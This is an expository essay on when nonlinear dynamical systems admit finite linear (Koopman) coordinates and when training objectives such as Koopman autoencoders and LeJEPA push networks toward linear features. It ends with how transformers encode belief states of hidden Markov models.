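The system x′ = x(1 − x²)/(1 + x²) meets the conditions. Its trajectories are bounded and it has three limit sets, so every continuous list that evolves linearly has the same values at −1, 0 and 1. This can also be shown more directly. A trajectory that starts just above 0 has come from 0 and will settle at 1. No linear system allows this, because a coordinate that grows exponentially as it leaves a resting point never stops growing. The list must therefore be constant from 0 to 1, so it cannot distinguish the states between them.

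The theorem also rules out continuous linear embeddings for the two-valley ball with friction and for the chaotic Lorenz equations, and it explains why the cycle example had to leave out the origin. It does not apply to the rotating sphere, which has uncountably many limit sets because every circle of latitude is one, or to the bent plane, where many trajectories run off to infinity. But Kvalheim and Arathoon proved that, even when some trajectories run off to infinity, a system on a connected state space has no continuous linear embedding if it has a bounded attractor that does not attract every state.

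A single basin is much easier to linearise. For positive x, let y = 1/x − x. The chain rule gives y′ = −y, and each value of y corresponds to exactly one positive x, so this one coordinate linearises the entire basin of 1. It grows without limit as x approaches 0, and Kvalheim and Arathoon proved that continuous linear embeddings always do this at the edge of a basin.

Neural networks normally compute continuous functions, so the theorem also limits what they can learn. Suppose a researcher trains a network on pairs of states a short time apart, and the samples gradually fill the state space. Liu and colleagues proved that any continuous list that distinguishes two limit sets will fail to fit the data exactly once the interval is short enough and there are enough samples. As the data improve, the lists that fit perfectly converge to ones that merge all the limit sets. This result covers only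 perfect fits, so a network with a small error could still distinguish the limit sets.

### Which basin the state is in

Let s be 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative. A trajectory never crosses 0, so s stays constant along it and is therefore an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1. Together, s and y evolve linearly and determine every state except x = 0. The only defect is that s is discontinuous at x = 0, the boundary between the basins.

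A network with continuous activations can only approximate the jump. The function tanh(100x) is within 0.04 of s wherever x is more than 0.02 from the boundary. If the starting states are spread evenly between −2 and 2, only 1% of them are closer than that. Linear evolution fails for that 1%, because tanh(100x) drifts towards 1 or −1 as the state leaves the boundary. An experimenter could look for this drift in a network's activations.

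Many features that probes find are categories, such as the language of a text. If a category stays fixed as the text continues, its label behaves like s. The theorem does not rule out such a label in a language model, because texts are separate sequences of tokens with no continuous path between them.

But linear evolution does not explain why a network represents a fixed category as a direction. With four categories, a network could place them at 1, 2, 3 and 4 along one axis, give each its own axis, or arrange them in a square. None of these codes changes over time, so all of them evolve linearly, and something else must determine which one the network uses. Evidence about dynamics is more informative for features that change over time.

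### A frequency that depends on energy

The frequency of a frictionless pendulum falls continuously towards zero as its swings get larger. In units where a small swing takes 2π, or about 6.28, a swing that starts 90 degrees from the bottom takes 7.42 and one that starts at 170 degrees takes 15.3. A finite matrix has finitely many eigenvalues, so it can produce only finitely many of these frequencies. If it uses the small-swing frequency to predict the 90-degree swing, it will be half a cycle out after about three swings.

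A finite list of continuous observables that evolves linearly can encode the pendulum's energy, but not its position within the swing. Suppose a continuous observable φ rotates in the complex plane at the same nonzero rate for every energy. The pendulum returns to its original state after one full swing, so φ must return to its original value, which means it has either made a whole number of turns or been zero throughout. The duration of a swing changes smoothly with energy, so the number of turns can be whole only at isolated energies. At all other energies φ is zero, and by continuity it is zero everywhere. An observable that steadily grew or shrank could not return to its original value either.

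Mathematicians call a continuous range of frequencies like this a continuous spectrum. Kvalheim and Arathoon's results, which cover the pendulum as a special case, show that if a state space is bounded and includes its edges, a continuous linear embedding exists only when the motion is a combination of finitely many rotations, each with a fixed speed. The rotating sphere, unlike the pendulum, meets this condition.

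*Deep learning for universal linear embeddings of nonlinear dynamics* (Lusch, Kutz and Brunton, 2017) lets the matrix vary with the coordinates. One network turns the pendulum's angle and velocity into two coordinates, and another turns the coordinates back into the angle and velocity. A third network computes a frequency from the coordinates' distance from the origin, and the model rotates the coordinates at that frequency to predict the next step. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the state, accurate prediction, and agreement between the rotated coordinates and those computed from the actual next state.

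After training on 15,000 short trajectories, the model placed the pendulum's swings on nearly concentric circles, with a different speed for each circle. Its predictions stayed within 10% of the true values for longer at low energies than at high ones. Lusch and colleagues conjecture that earlier networks with one fixed matrix needed many coordinates because they approximated the changing frequency with a long series of harmonics.

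The model's dynamics are linear within each circle but not across circles, because the sum of two points on different circles lies on a third circle and turns at a third speed. Letting the matrix depend on the state also weakens the claim of linearity. For any nonzero point and any target, some matrix maps the point to the target, so without restrictions on the matrix, every system would qualify as linear. The pendulum model is informative because its matrix is always a rotation and depends on only one number.

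Su, Shu and colleagues (2026) allow more variation in *KoopGen*. Their model has a set of fixed matrices, some of which rotate the coordinates while others stretch or shrink them. A gating network uses the current coordinates to set the weight of each matrix. They compared the model with that of Lusch and colleagues and with one that has a single fixed matrix, on predictions up to 50 steps ahead for four systems.

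KoopGen had the smallest errors on all four systems. The model of Lusch and colleagues beat the fixed matrix on the pendulum and the three-variable Lorenz system, but did much worse on larger chaotic systems. On a 36-variable model of the atmosphere, KoopGen's errors were clearly smaller than the other models' after about 20 steps. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes a chaotic pattern in space and time, the other two models' errors grew rapidly after about 30 steps, while KoopGen's grew much more slowly.

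These results support varying the matrix, but they are not evidence that chaotic systems have a few linear coordinates. For the 36-variable system, KoopGen used 64 coordinates and 72 matrices. For the pendulum, the weights on its two matrices change during each swing, so the dynamics are no longer linear even at a single energy.

### Chaos that forgets its starting point

Many chaotic systems are mixing, which means that the correlation between any measurement now and any measurement n steps later fades to zero as n grows. Once a mixing system has settled into its long-run behaviour, its only eigenfunctions with finite variance are constants. Suppose φ were a nonzero eigenfunction with average zero and finite variance. Long-run averages do not change from one step to the next, so the variance of φ stays the same and its eigenvalue must have size 1. The correlation between φ now and φ later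 then never fades, which contradicts mixing.

If a system's Koopman operator has no eigenfunctions except constants, it has no finite-dimensional invariant subspace except the constants either. The operator would act on such a subspace as a finite matrix, which always has at least one eigenvector, and that eigenvector would be an eigenfunction. *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, 2024) gives the example of the standard Lorenz system, whose Koopman operator has no eigenvalue except 1 on the attractor.

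The same equations can produce both kinds of behaviour, so a researcher can't tell from their form alone whether a system has linear coordinates. Colbrook and colleagues simulated fluid in a square box with a moving lid at different Reynolds numbers, which measure how strongly inertia dominates viscosity. Up to about 10,000, the flow settled into a steady state. Above that it became periodic, and from 15,000 it combined two frequencies. Around 18,000, a few percent of the variation in the fluid's kinetic energy moved into the continuous spectrum, and by 22,000 no regular component remained. Between those last two values, a network could find linear coordinates for the regular part of the motion but not for the rest.

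### What trajectories can reveal

If the equations are unknown, even unlimited data may not settle the question. Colbrook and colleagues proved this for a class of well-behaved systems, whose rules are smooth, reversible and area-preserving on the surface of a torus, with a known limit on how sharply they vary. An algorithm can measure the next state from any number of points, to any accuracy. Even so, no algorithm can converge, as it receives more data, to the correct answer for every such system about whether the Koopman operator has an eigenvalue other than 1. Nor can one converge to the full set of eigenvalues. Randomised algorithms cannot guarantee success with a probability above 50%.

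The proofs use an adversary. Whenever the algorithm gives an answer, it has used only finitely many measurements. The adversary alters the system between the measured points so that the data still fit but the correct answer changes. Repeating this at ever finer scales produces a single system on which the algorithm keeps changing its answer.

A researcher can solve the problem with two nested limits, first letting the length of the recording grow without limit for a fixed number of observables, and only then increasing the number of observables. But no general rule can determine how long the recording must be before the researcher adds more observables. The theorem applies to methods that must work for a whole class of systems, so it does not rule out settling the question for one system whose equations are known.

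Approximate eigenfunctions, observables that K multiplies by a constant up to a small error ε, are easier to find. If ε is 0.01, the error after ten steps is at most about 0.1 times the observable's typical size. For the same class of torus systems, Colbrook and colleagues give an algorithm that finds approximate eigenfunctions and bounds their errors. They also applied the approach to monthly satellite maps of Arctic sea ice. EDMD produced many spurious eigenvalues, but it also produced 17 with small errors, including ones for the yearly cycle and for a slow decline. Forecasts built from reliable modes like these were more accurate than those of a leading deep-learning model when predicting more than a month ahead.

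Similarly, a matrix that predicts a neural network's activations well for 20 steps is evidence of approximate linear coordinates over about 20 steps, but it does not show that the underlying system has exact ones.

### When to expect a few linear coordinates

The systems so far have run without outside input, but robots receive motor commands and games receive moves. In *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems*, Shang, Haseli and colleagues (2026) worked out when systems with inputs have an exact linear model in which the inputs appear only as an added weighted sum. After a change of coordinates, the system must split into two parts. The first contains all the nonlinearity and is unaffected by the inputs, and the second responds linearly to them. For the model to be finite, the first part must also have a finite linear model of its own.

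For example, suppose that w halves at every step and the next x is x + w² + u, where u is the input. The list x, w and w² is complete, because w² is divided by four at every step. If instead the next x is x + u and the next w is w + x², the list must include x², whose next value is x² + 2xu + u². The product xu is not a weighted sum of the list and the input. A looser kind of model avoids some of these failures by using a different matrix for each input.

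A finite set of linear coordinates can still be large. A motion that combines 1,000 independent frequencies needs at least 2,000 coordinates, two for each frequency. If linear representations come from linear structure in the world, they should be most common in networks trained on systems near the top of this table.

| Kind of system | Finite list of linear coordinates |
|---|---|
| Settles at one resting point | Yes, throughout the basin |
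| Settles into one cycle, or a combination of fixed frequencies | Yes, if each trajectory falls into step with one on the attractor and the matching is continuous |
| Has finitely many possible states | Always, with one entry per state, but short only if the states are few or have special structure |
| Responds to inputs | Only if the inputs act linearly and the nonlinear part runs by itself with a finite linear model |
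| Has several attractors | Within each suitable basin, plus a basin label that jumps at the boundaries |
| Is partly regular and partly chaotic | For the regular part only |
| Oscillates at a frequency that depends on energy | For the energy, but not for the position within a cycle |
| Is chaotic and mixing | Only constants, though approximate coordinates may work for a limited time |

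## When training to predict a system yields linear features

The parabola system has three observables that evolve linearly, but a network that learns to predict the system doesn't have to represent them. If its later layers are nonlinear and large enough, they can recover the state from any invertible encoding, apply the original equations and output the correct next state. For example, a network for the squaring system could store x and square it in later layers. Storing log₂ x would reduce the work to one multiplication but wouldn't improve the predictions, so a loss that measures only prediction error wouldn't favour either network.

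Linear coordinates can therefore exist without any network learning them. The world's structure can explain linear features only if something about training makes the other encodings worse.

### Allowing only a matrix between time steps

The most direct method is to replace the nonlinear predictor with a single fixed matrix, as a basic Koopman autoencoder does. Its encoder and decoder are like those of the earlier pendulum model and can be highly nonlinear, but if the coordinates don't evolve linearly, the matrix mispredicts them and the loss rises.

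Long prediction horizons add to this pressure. A matrix that is slightly wrong after one step can be badly wrong after 30, so the review *Koopman operator theory* (2026) stresses finding nearly invariant subspaces for predicting several steps ahead. A long horizon adds much less pressure if the predictor is nonlinear, because a nonlinear predictor that is exact for one step remains exact for 30, whatever the encoding.

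Lusch and colleagues, who built the pendulum model, compared decoded predictions with the true state up to 30 steps ahead. They also tested the method on the parabola system, with rates of −0.05 and −1. The network learned one linear and one quadratic eigenfunction, matching the exact solutions x₁ and x₂ − 1.11x₁². The learned rates stayed close to the true ones even when the model could vary them from state to state. The network needed only two coordinates, not three, because the nonlinear decoder can compute x₁². A linear probe for x₂, one of the original variables, would make errors, as in the cycle example.

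The simplified model of flow past a cylinder has an unstable resting point inside a limit cycle, so by the theorem on limit sets, no continuous list of linearly evolving observables can distinguish the two. The network could vary its matrix, however, and the rotation speed stayed almost constant at its true value while the growth rate was positive inside the cycle and negative outside it.

Training a representation to evolve linearly can still produce poor coordinates. *Information Shapes Koopman Representation* found that, on the vortices that form behind a cylinder, some eigenvalues of an ordinary Koopman autoencoder shrank towards zero and its long predictions drifted away from the true cycle. Adding training terms that reward lasting information and variation in many directions cut the normalised error at 50 steps from 0.233 to 0.138. In a test on pendulum images, the representation kept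 the circle of angles but lost the velocity when the term for variation in many directions was removed.

Koopman autoencoders show that networks can find linear coordinates when training requires them. They provide little evidence about why other networks have linear features, because the experimenter imposed the linearity.

### Comparing representations

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, encodes two related observations, such as two frames of a video. It is trained to predict one representation from the other, without a decoder to reconstruct the pixels. As with learned Koopman observables, training needs a further constraint to stop the encoder from giving every input the same output.

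*Koopman Invariants as Drivers of Emergent Time-Series Clustering in Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2025) studied a JEPA with a linear predictor on time series that stay in one regime for long periods. A label for a lasting regime is nearly constant over time, so it is almost an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1. The learned predictor matrix had its main eigenvalues near 1, and it barely moved the centres of the regime clusters. But the loss is the same after any invertible linear change of coordinates, so the loss determines the subspace but not the axes. Starting the predictor close to the identity matrix produced interpretable axes.

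LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, has no predictor. One term of its loss pulls the two representations together, and the other, SIGReg, pushes the outputs towards a standard Gaussian distribution, which is a bell curve with the same spread in every direction and no correlations. Neither term explicitly requires linearity, but Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that in some worlds every optimal encoder is a linear function of the world's hidden variables.

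A list z of N hidden numbers, or latent variables, describes the world, including such things as an object's position and the brightness of the light. An unknown function g turns them into an observation, g(z), and may scramble them, as a camera does when it turns a scene into pixels. The encoder f receives only g(z), so its output as a function of the latent variables is h(z) = f(g(z)). The question is when h must be linear. A guarantee that it is linear is called linear identifiability.

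Write z′ for the latent variables behind the second observation. The theory makes three assumptions:

- The latent variables are independent of one another and change independently.
- z and z′ have the same distribution, so the world is stationary.
- Each variable changes by a fixed rule plus noise, and the noise does not depend on the variable's current value.

The main result adds that z is a standard Gaussian and that the rule is linear:

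z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

Here η is fresh standard Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a variable's current and next values. The factor √(1 − ρ²) keeps the variance at 1.

### Why a nonlinear feature costs more

LeJEPA's alignment loss is the average squared distance between h(z) and h(z′). Each output has variance 1, so it contributes 2 − 2c to the loss, where c is the correlation between its values in the two observations. Minimising the loss therefore means finding the outputs that change least.

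The stochastic Koopman operator T, which gives the expected value of an observable at the next step, determines these correlations. For a single latent variable in the Gaussian world,

T(z) = ρz

T(z² − 1) = ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1)

T(z³ − 3z) = ρ³(z³ − 3z)

These eigenfunctions are the first three Hermite polynomials, and the one of degree d has eigenvalue ρᵈ. The earlier example with z² − 4 is the second of them in different units. Hermite polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated, even across the two observations, and any output with finite variance is a weighted sum of them. If w₁ is the share of an output's variance that is linear, w₂ the share that is quadratic and so on, then

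c = w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

The shares add up to 1 and ρ is the largest of the powers, so c reaches its maximum, ρ, only when w₁ = 1.

Suppose ρ = 0.9. A linear output has a correlation of 0.9 and a loss of 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. An output whose variance is 80% linear and 20% quadratic has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882 and a loss of 0.236. The loss is higher because noise changes the quadratic part more than the linear part from one observation to the next.

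The same argument applies to several latent variables, with products such as z₁z₂ counted as quadratic. Every optimal output is a weighted sum of latent variables, so h(z) = Qz. The first theorem is that the matrix Q can only rotate or reflect the latent variables, because the outputs must be uncorrelated and have variance 1. The representation then follows the same rule as the world, with an expected next value of ρh(z), so it evolves linearly and the latent variables can be read from it linearly.

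The proof allows h to be any function with a finite average, whatever network computes it. The architecture needs only enough capacity to undo the scrambling. Linear features here depend on the loss and on a world whose variables already evolve linearly on average, not on the network's linear parts.

Training never reaches the exact optimum, so a second theorem bounds the error. Let δ be the amount by which the loss exceeds the linear optimum, let ε measure how far the outputs' covariance is from the target, and let D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). Then the average squared distance between h(z) and some rotation of z is at most D + (ε + D)². In the example, δ is 0.036 and 2ρ(1 − ρ) is 0.18, so D is 0.2, which equals the quadratic share. With ε = 0, the bound is 0.24, and the true distance is about 0.21.

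By the formula, the pressure towards linearity is weak when ρ is close to 1. At ρ = 0.99, the same 20% quadratic feature adds only about 0.004 to the loss, because z and z′ are so similar that almost any smooth feature is stable.

A further theorem shows that if the cost of a plan depends only on quantities that rotations preserve, such as the distance to a goal, the best plan is the same in the learned coordinates as in the true ones. The theorem takes the effects of actions as given, but *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) points out that learning from passive pairs of observations doesn't guarantee that a model identifies those effects.

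### Why the world has to be Gaussian

Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse. Within their class of worlds, if every optimal encoder is linear when training fixes only the covariance of the outputs, the latent variables must be Gaussian. The proof treats each variable as a continuous random motion with noise of constant strength K. If p is the variable's long-run density, an eigenfunction φ that decays at rate λ satisfies

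(K/p)(pφ′)′ = −λφ

where the prime now means a derivative with respect to z. A linear encoder requires φ = z to be a solution. Then φ′ = 1 and the equation becomes K(log p)′ = −λz, so log p is a constant minus a multiple of z². Only a Gaussian has that density.

For other distributions, the slowest eigenfunction still rises steadily with z, so it preserves the order of values but stretches some ranges and compresses others. For a particle that diffuses evenly between walls at −1 and 1, the slowest feature is sin(πz/2), which is steep in the middle and flat near the walls. A linear probe would still explain 98.6% of the variance in z, so an experimenter can't tell from a good probe score whether the conditions of the theorem hold.

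In these continuous motions, a variable's long-run density is Gaussian exactly when the average pull on the variable is a linear function of its value, so requiring the variable to be Gaussian is the same as requiring it to evolve linearly on average. The loss selects slow eigenfunctions of the Koopman operator, and a physical variable has an exact linear readout when it is one of them. If it isn't, the network can learn a linearly evolving coordinate that is a distorted version of the variable a researcher would probe for.

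In discrete time, a Gaussian distribution is not enough for the Hermite argument to hold. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a rule that flips the sign of every value between −1 and 1, then shrinks the variable and adds noise. The variable stays Gaussian, but its expected next value is no longer a linear function of its current value, so the argument fails.

They conclude that identifiability always depends on both the world and the learner. This makes it harder to attribute linear features to either the world or the training objective alone. In the Gaussian world, linearly evolving coordinates exist even if no network is trained, but a loss that rewarded only reconstruction would not favor them. The same LeJEPA loss also gives distorted features when the world's variables are not Gaussian.

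The same mathematics appeared earlier in slow feature analysis, a method that Laurenz Wiskott and Terrence Sejnowski published in 2002. It finds the most slowly varying functions of a signal that are uncorrelated and have a fixed variance. This is LeJEPA's objective with only the covariance constraint. In 2014, Henning Sprekeler and colleagues showed that the slowest outputs of slow feature analysis are monotonic functions of independent hidden sources. They extracted the sources one at a time, removing each source's nonlinear transformations before looking for the next. This procedure can recover individual variables, whereas LeJEPA recovers them only up to a rotation, but errors accumulate and make it unreliable beyond about six sources.

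### Tests with known latent variables

Klindt and colleagues first scrambled two Gaussian variables with four nonlinear functions, and LeJEPA undid all four up to a rotation. One function twisted the plane into a spiral without changing the variables' Gaussian distribution. The observations already had the distribution that SIGReg encourages, so only the comparison between paired observations could untwist them. Recovery also depended on balancing the two parts of the loss. It was poor with very little weight on SIGReg, and with half the weight on SIGReg, the representation carried almost no information about the latent variables.

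They then increased the number of latent variables from 2 to 4,096. A linear map from the raw observations explained 72 to 78% of the variance in the latent variables. A linear map from LeJEPA's representation explained more than 99.9% for up to 2,048 variables. With 4,096 variables it explained 66%, but increasing the batch size from 256 to 1,024 restored this to 99.9%. The encoder in these tests had the same kind of layers as the scrambling function, in reverse, so it was certain to be able to undo the scrambling, which an ordinary network might not be able to do.

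To test the converse, they varied the shape of the latent distribution from very heavy tails, through the Laplace and Gaussian distributions, to nearly uniform (shape parameter 1/8 to 32, with 2 for the Gaussian). They compared SIGReg with VICReg, which constrains only variances and correlations, and with InfoNCE, which pushes unrelated observations apart. Linear recovery was best when the latent distribution was Gaussian, for all three methods and all four scrambling functions.

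The decline on either side of the peak depended on the method. VICReg's recovery collapsed when the tails were heavier than a Gaussian's, while SIGReg and InfoNCE kept high scores over a wide range. SIGReg cannot recover non-Gaussian variables exactly, because a rotation of them would not have the Gaussian distribution that SIGReg requires. But the features remain approximately linear under moderate departures from the theory's assumptions, which makes the result more relevant to real data than the exact theorem alone would be.

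The Reacher experiment is closer to practice. It uses a simulated arm with two joints, which the encoder sees only as 64-by-64-pixel images. When the researchers drew pairs of joint angles from the Gaussian process and rendered them, a linear map from the representation explained 95% of the variance in the angles for ρ between 0.9 and 0.99, and 67% for ρ = 0.3. They then trained the same encoder on pairs of frames from 10,000 episodes in which a trained controller moved the arm.

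The results were much worse. With frames one step apart, a linear probe explained 71% of the variance in the shoulder angle and none in the wrist angle. With frames eight steps apart, it explained 80% and 78%, but the reverse map, from angles to representation, explained only 50%. Other separations gave lower totals. Consecutive frames were almost identical, so the loss provided little training signal. At long separations, the controller's non-Gaussian behavior became noticeable.

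This comparison nearly separates the effect of data statistics from that of the world's structure, since the arm, the renderer and the encoder were the same in both conditions. However, the Gaussian pairs did not follow the arm's own motion, so the dynamics changed along with the distribution of poses. The researchers also scored every encoder on Gaussian poses, so the encoders trained on episodes were tested on a different distribution from their training data, which may account for part of the gap.

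For planning, the Gaussian encoder did about as well as the true joint angles. Over 30 pairs of start and goal positions, straight lines in its representation corresponded to nearly straight paths in the joint angles, while those in the other encoder's representation corresponded to longer, curved paths.

### A predictor, spare dimensions and photographs

Many world models have a predictor, so Klindt and colleagues added one and trained on eight latent variables. Linear recovery was 98.9% without a predictor, 98.7% with a linear one and 98.8% with an MLP. The linear predictor converged to ρ times the identity matrix, which is the true transition. They did not prove that training with a predictor must give linear features, and they cautioned that an MLP predictor could in principle absorb a nonlinear distortion without changing the loss.

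In the Gaussian world, the Hermite expansion appears to rule that out, as long as the outputs stay uncorrelated with variance 1. For the 80/20 feature with ρ = 0.9, even a perfect predictor that knew z could explain only 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.81² = 0.779 of the variance in the feature's next value. The error is therefore 0.221, compared with 0.19 for a linear feature. The predictor can undo a distortion of the current state but cannot foresee the noise, which affects the nonlinear feature more.

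Training favors linear features because of both the loss and the system's randomness. If the system were deterministic, a flexible predictor could predict equally well from any invertible encoding.

The theorems also assume that the encoder has exactly as many outputs as there are latent variables. When Klindt and colleagues gave it four outputs for eight variables, it kept a four-dimensional part of the latent space and lost the rest. For the spiral, which has two latent variables, an encoder with eight outputs filled the spare dimensions with nonlinear functions of those variables. A linear probe still recovered 97.6% of the variance in the latent variables, but they linearly explained only 61% of the variation in the outputs.

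Large networks usually have far more activations than any one system has variables. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) notes that, in that case, making all the outputs Gaussian doesn't determine which subspace carries the latent variables. Whether the guarantee still holds approximately is an open question.

Real photographs have no list of true latent variables, so Klindt and colleagues used labels that people had given to ImageNet photographs, such as whether an object's pose or colour was unusual. For the nine labels with enough examples, linear probes on LeJEPA averaged 67.7% balanced accuracy, compared with 58.9% for DINO and 62.8% for iBOT, two other methods trained on the same images. An untrained network scored 54.5%, and chance is 50%.

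LeJEPA's representation thus made the labels easier to decode, but it was not clearly more linear than the others. Replacing the linear probe with an MLP improved accuracy by only one to three percentage points for every trained encoder. If LeJEPA were especially likely to produce linear features, the other encoders should have gained noticeably more from the MLP than LeJEPA did.

### How realistic the assumptions are

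Independence is doubtful for most scenes. A cup's position depends on where the table is, and the joints of an arm move together when it reaches for something. Stationarity excludes any system that is still settling, including the parabola system before it comes to rest. It is more plausible for long recordings of something that keeps moving. Additive noise of constant strength is a reasonable approximation for many physical variables over short intervals, but it fails when the disturbances grow with the variable, as they do for prices or populations.

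Klindt and colleagues argue that the variables that matter for a task tend to be Gaussian because they are often sums of many small influences. They acknowledge that this is an argument rather than evidence. The controller's joint angles in their own experiments are a counterexample, because the wrist spent much of its time near its two limits.

The main theorem also requires all the variables to change at similar speeds. This may be its least realistic requirement, since in a video of a street, the light may change over hours and the cars over seconds. Suppose a slow variable has ρ = 0.99 and a fast one has ρ = 0.9. The square of the slow variable has eigenvalue 0.99² ≈ 0.98, so it is more stable than the fast variable. If training fixes only the covariance, an encoder with two outputs does best by representing the slow variable and its square and ignoring the fast one. Klindt and colleagues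 saw this substitution in trained encoders. It is avoided only if the fastest variable loses its correlation less than twice as quickly as the slowest.

A loss without a predictor also favours features that change slowly over features that evolve linearly. Suppose an angle advances by a quarter turn between observations. Its cosine and sine evolve linearly, but the cosine has zero correlation with its value one step later, so LeJEPA's loss would be no lower for it than for noise. A linear predictor could rotate the pair to match the next values exactly.

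Angles cause a second difficulty because they lie on a circle. If an angle diffuses evenly, its slowest features are again the cosine and sine, which together trace a circle, whereas a Gaussian target requires a filled cloud of points. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) compares a robot that moves in a plane, an object seen from every direction and an arm with two rotating joints. Their states form a plane, a sphere and a torus, respectively. The paper concludes that the Gaussian is not the unique choice for all such worlds, and that the loss's target distribution should match the shape of the latent space. A loss designed for a different shape can therefore prevent a network from learning a simple linear description of the world, even when one exists.

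### Recovering the individual variables

A rotation doesn't affect linear probes, because a weighted sum of rotated variables is still a weighted sum of the originals. But after a rotation, a single output needn't correspond to a single variable. If one output mixes the position of a cup with that of a knife, a robot that changes this output to move the cup will also plan to move the knife.

Further training on the distribution of the outputs cannot remove the rotation, because rotating a standard Gaussian leaves it unchanged. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) uses the observations instead. It defines a latent variable's footprint as the set of observed quantities, such as pixels, that change when the variable changes. Suppose one variable affects pixels 1 and 2, and another affects pixels 2 and 3, giving four links between variables and pixels. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees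 makes each new variable affect all three pixels, giving six links. The rotation with the fewest links therefore separates the variables.

They prove that this works whenever no two variables have the same footprint, provided that the effects of different variables don't cancel exactly. The method then recovers the variables up to their order and sign. Footprints can overlap, and one can contain another, as when the lighting affects every pixel and an object's position affects only some. If two variables affected exactly pixels 1 and 2, every rotation of the pair would have four links, and the method could not separate them.

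In practice, Zheng and colleagues freeze a trained encoder and use local regressions to estimate how the observations change with each output. They then search for the rotation that minimises the total size of these effects, which is a smoother objective than the number of links. On encoders trained from images, this rotation matched one fitted with the true labels, while standard methods that use only the outputs left the variables mixed. When they gave two variables identical footprints, the method failed to recover them, as the theorem predicts, but it still found the plane containing the pair.

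DSReg needs linear features as its starting point, so it depends on the assumptions behind LeJEPA's guarantee. On one set of simple shapes, where the encoder only partly met those assumptions, the quality of the encoder's linear features limited how well DSReg separated the variables. All the tests used simulated or rendered data.

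## Linear encoding of beliefs about a hidden state

The encoders in the previous section received observations that determined the hidden variables, so undoing the scrambling was enough to recover them. Text is harder because a sentence about a bank may not show whether the story concerns money or a river, and the next word is partly random in either case. To predict the next word as well as possible, a network has to represent the probability of each possibility. These probabilities may or may not be weighted sums of the network's activations.

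### Hidden Markov models and the belief update

The standard simple model of this situation is a hidden Markov model (HMM), a system that moves randomly among a set of states and emits symbols. The probabilities of the next symbol and the next state depend only on the current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states.

Suppose the hidden states are A and B, and each persists with probability 0.9. A emits a 1 with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.3; otherwise each emits a 0. An observer who starts with even odds sees a 1. The weights of A and B become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the probability of A rises to 0.4/0.55 = 0.727. The state may then switch before the next symbol, so the probability that A emits that symbol is 0.9 × 0.727 + 0.1 × 0.273 = 0.682. The observer's belief state is the distribution over A and B given all the symbols seen so far.

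One matrix per symbol performs both steps. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that state i emits the symbol and the system then moves to state j. For the symbol 1,

```
M₁ = | 0.72  0.08 |
     | 0.03  0.27 |
```

Multiplying the row (0.5, 0.5) by M₁ gives (0.375, 0.175). Dividing by the sum, 0.55, gives (0.682, 0.318). For any belief b and symbol x, the new belief is

b Mₓ / (sum of the entries of b Mₓ)

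The multiplication is linear, but the division makes the update as a whole nonlinear. After seeing a 1, an observer who was certain of B gives A a probability of 0.1, and one who was certain of A gives A a probability of 0.9. An observer who started with even odds gives A a probability of 0.682, whereas a linear update would give the midpoint, 0.5.

An observer could postpone dividing the weights by their sum. A second 1 then turns (0.375, 0.175) into (0.275, 0.077). The sum of the new weights, 0.352, is the probability of seeing two 1s, and dividing the first weight by this sum gives the correct belief in A, 0.781. The weights evolve linearly for any given sequence of symbols, but they shrink towards zero as the sequence grows.

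The nonlinearity of individual updates also disappears on average, so beliefs evolve linearly in the average sense that applies to random systems. Each update divides by the probability of the symbol, and averaging over symbols multiplies by the same probability, so the expected next belief is bT, where T = M₀ + M₁ is the ordinary table of transition probabilities. If b_A is the probability of A, its expected next value is 0.1 + 0.8b_A.

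Predictions are linear in the belief too. The next symbol is a 1 with probability 0.3 + 0.5b_A. The probability that the next two symbols are x and then y is the sum of the entries of b Mₓ M_y, which is again a weighted sum of the entries of b. The same holds for longer continuations, so every expectation about the future is a linear readout of the belief. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any summary of the past that gives the same expectation as the full past for every function of the future.

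### Moving distributions instead of observables

The stochastic Koopman operator takes an observable to its expected value one step later. Between symbols, the observer performs the complementary operation of moving a probability distribution forward. With finitely many states, both operations use the matrix T.

Let g = (0.8, 0.3) be the chance of emitting a 1 in each state. Then Tg = (0.75, 0.35) is the chance of emitting a 1 one step later. An observer with the belief (0.727, 0.273) can average Tg and get 0.641, or first move the belief to (0.682, 0.318) and average g, which also gives 0.641. In general,

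(bT)g = b(Tg)

The operator that moves distributions is the Perron–Frobenius operator, the dual of the Koopman operator, and it has the same eigenvalues, here 1 and 0.8. When no new symbol arrives, the belief's distance from even odds is multiplied by 0.8 at each step, as in the earlier drop from 0.227 to 0.182.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) point out in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* that a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states can describe any process. Linear belief coordinates, like linear observables, are therefore informative only when there are few of them.

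### Belief geometry in trained transformers

A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used a three-state process called Mess3, in which each state persists with probability 0.9 and emits one symbol 85% of the time, with a different symbol for each state. The beliefs that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal inside the triangle.

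They trained a transformer with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next symbol. They then calculated the ideal belief for every possible input and fitted a linear map from the last layer's activations to the three probabilities. The map reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The pattern emerged gradually during training. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted map sent every input to the centre of the triangle.

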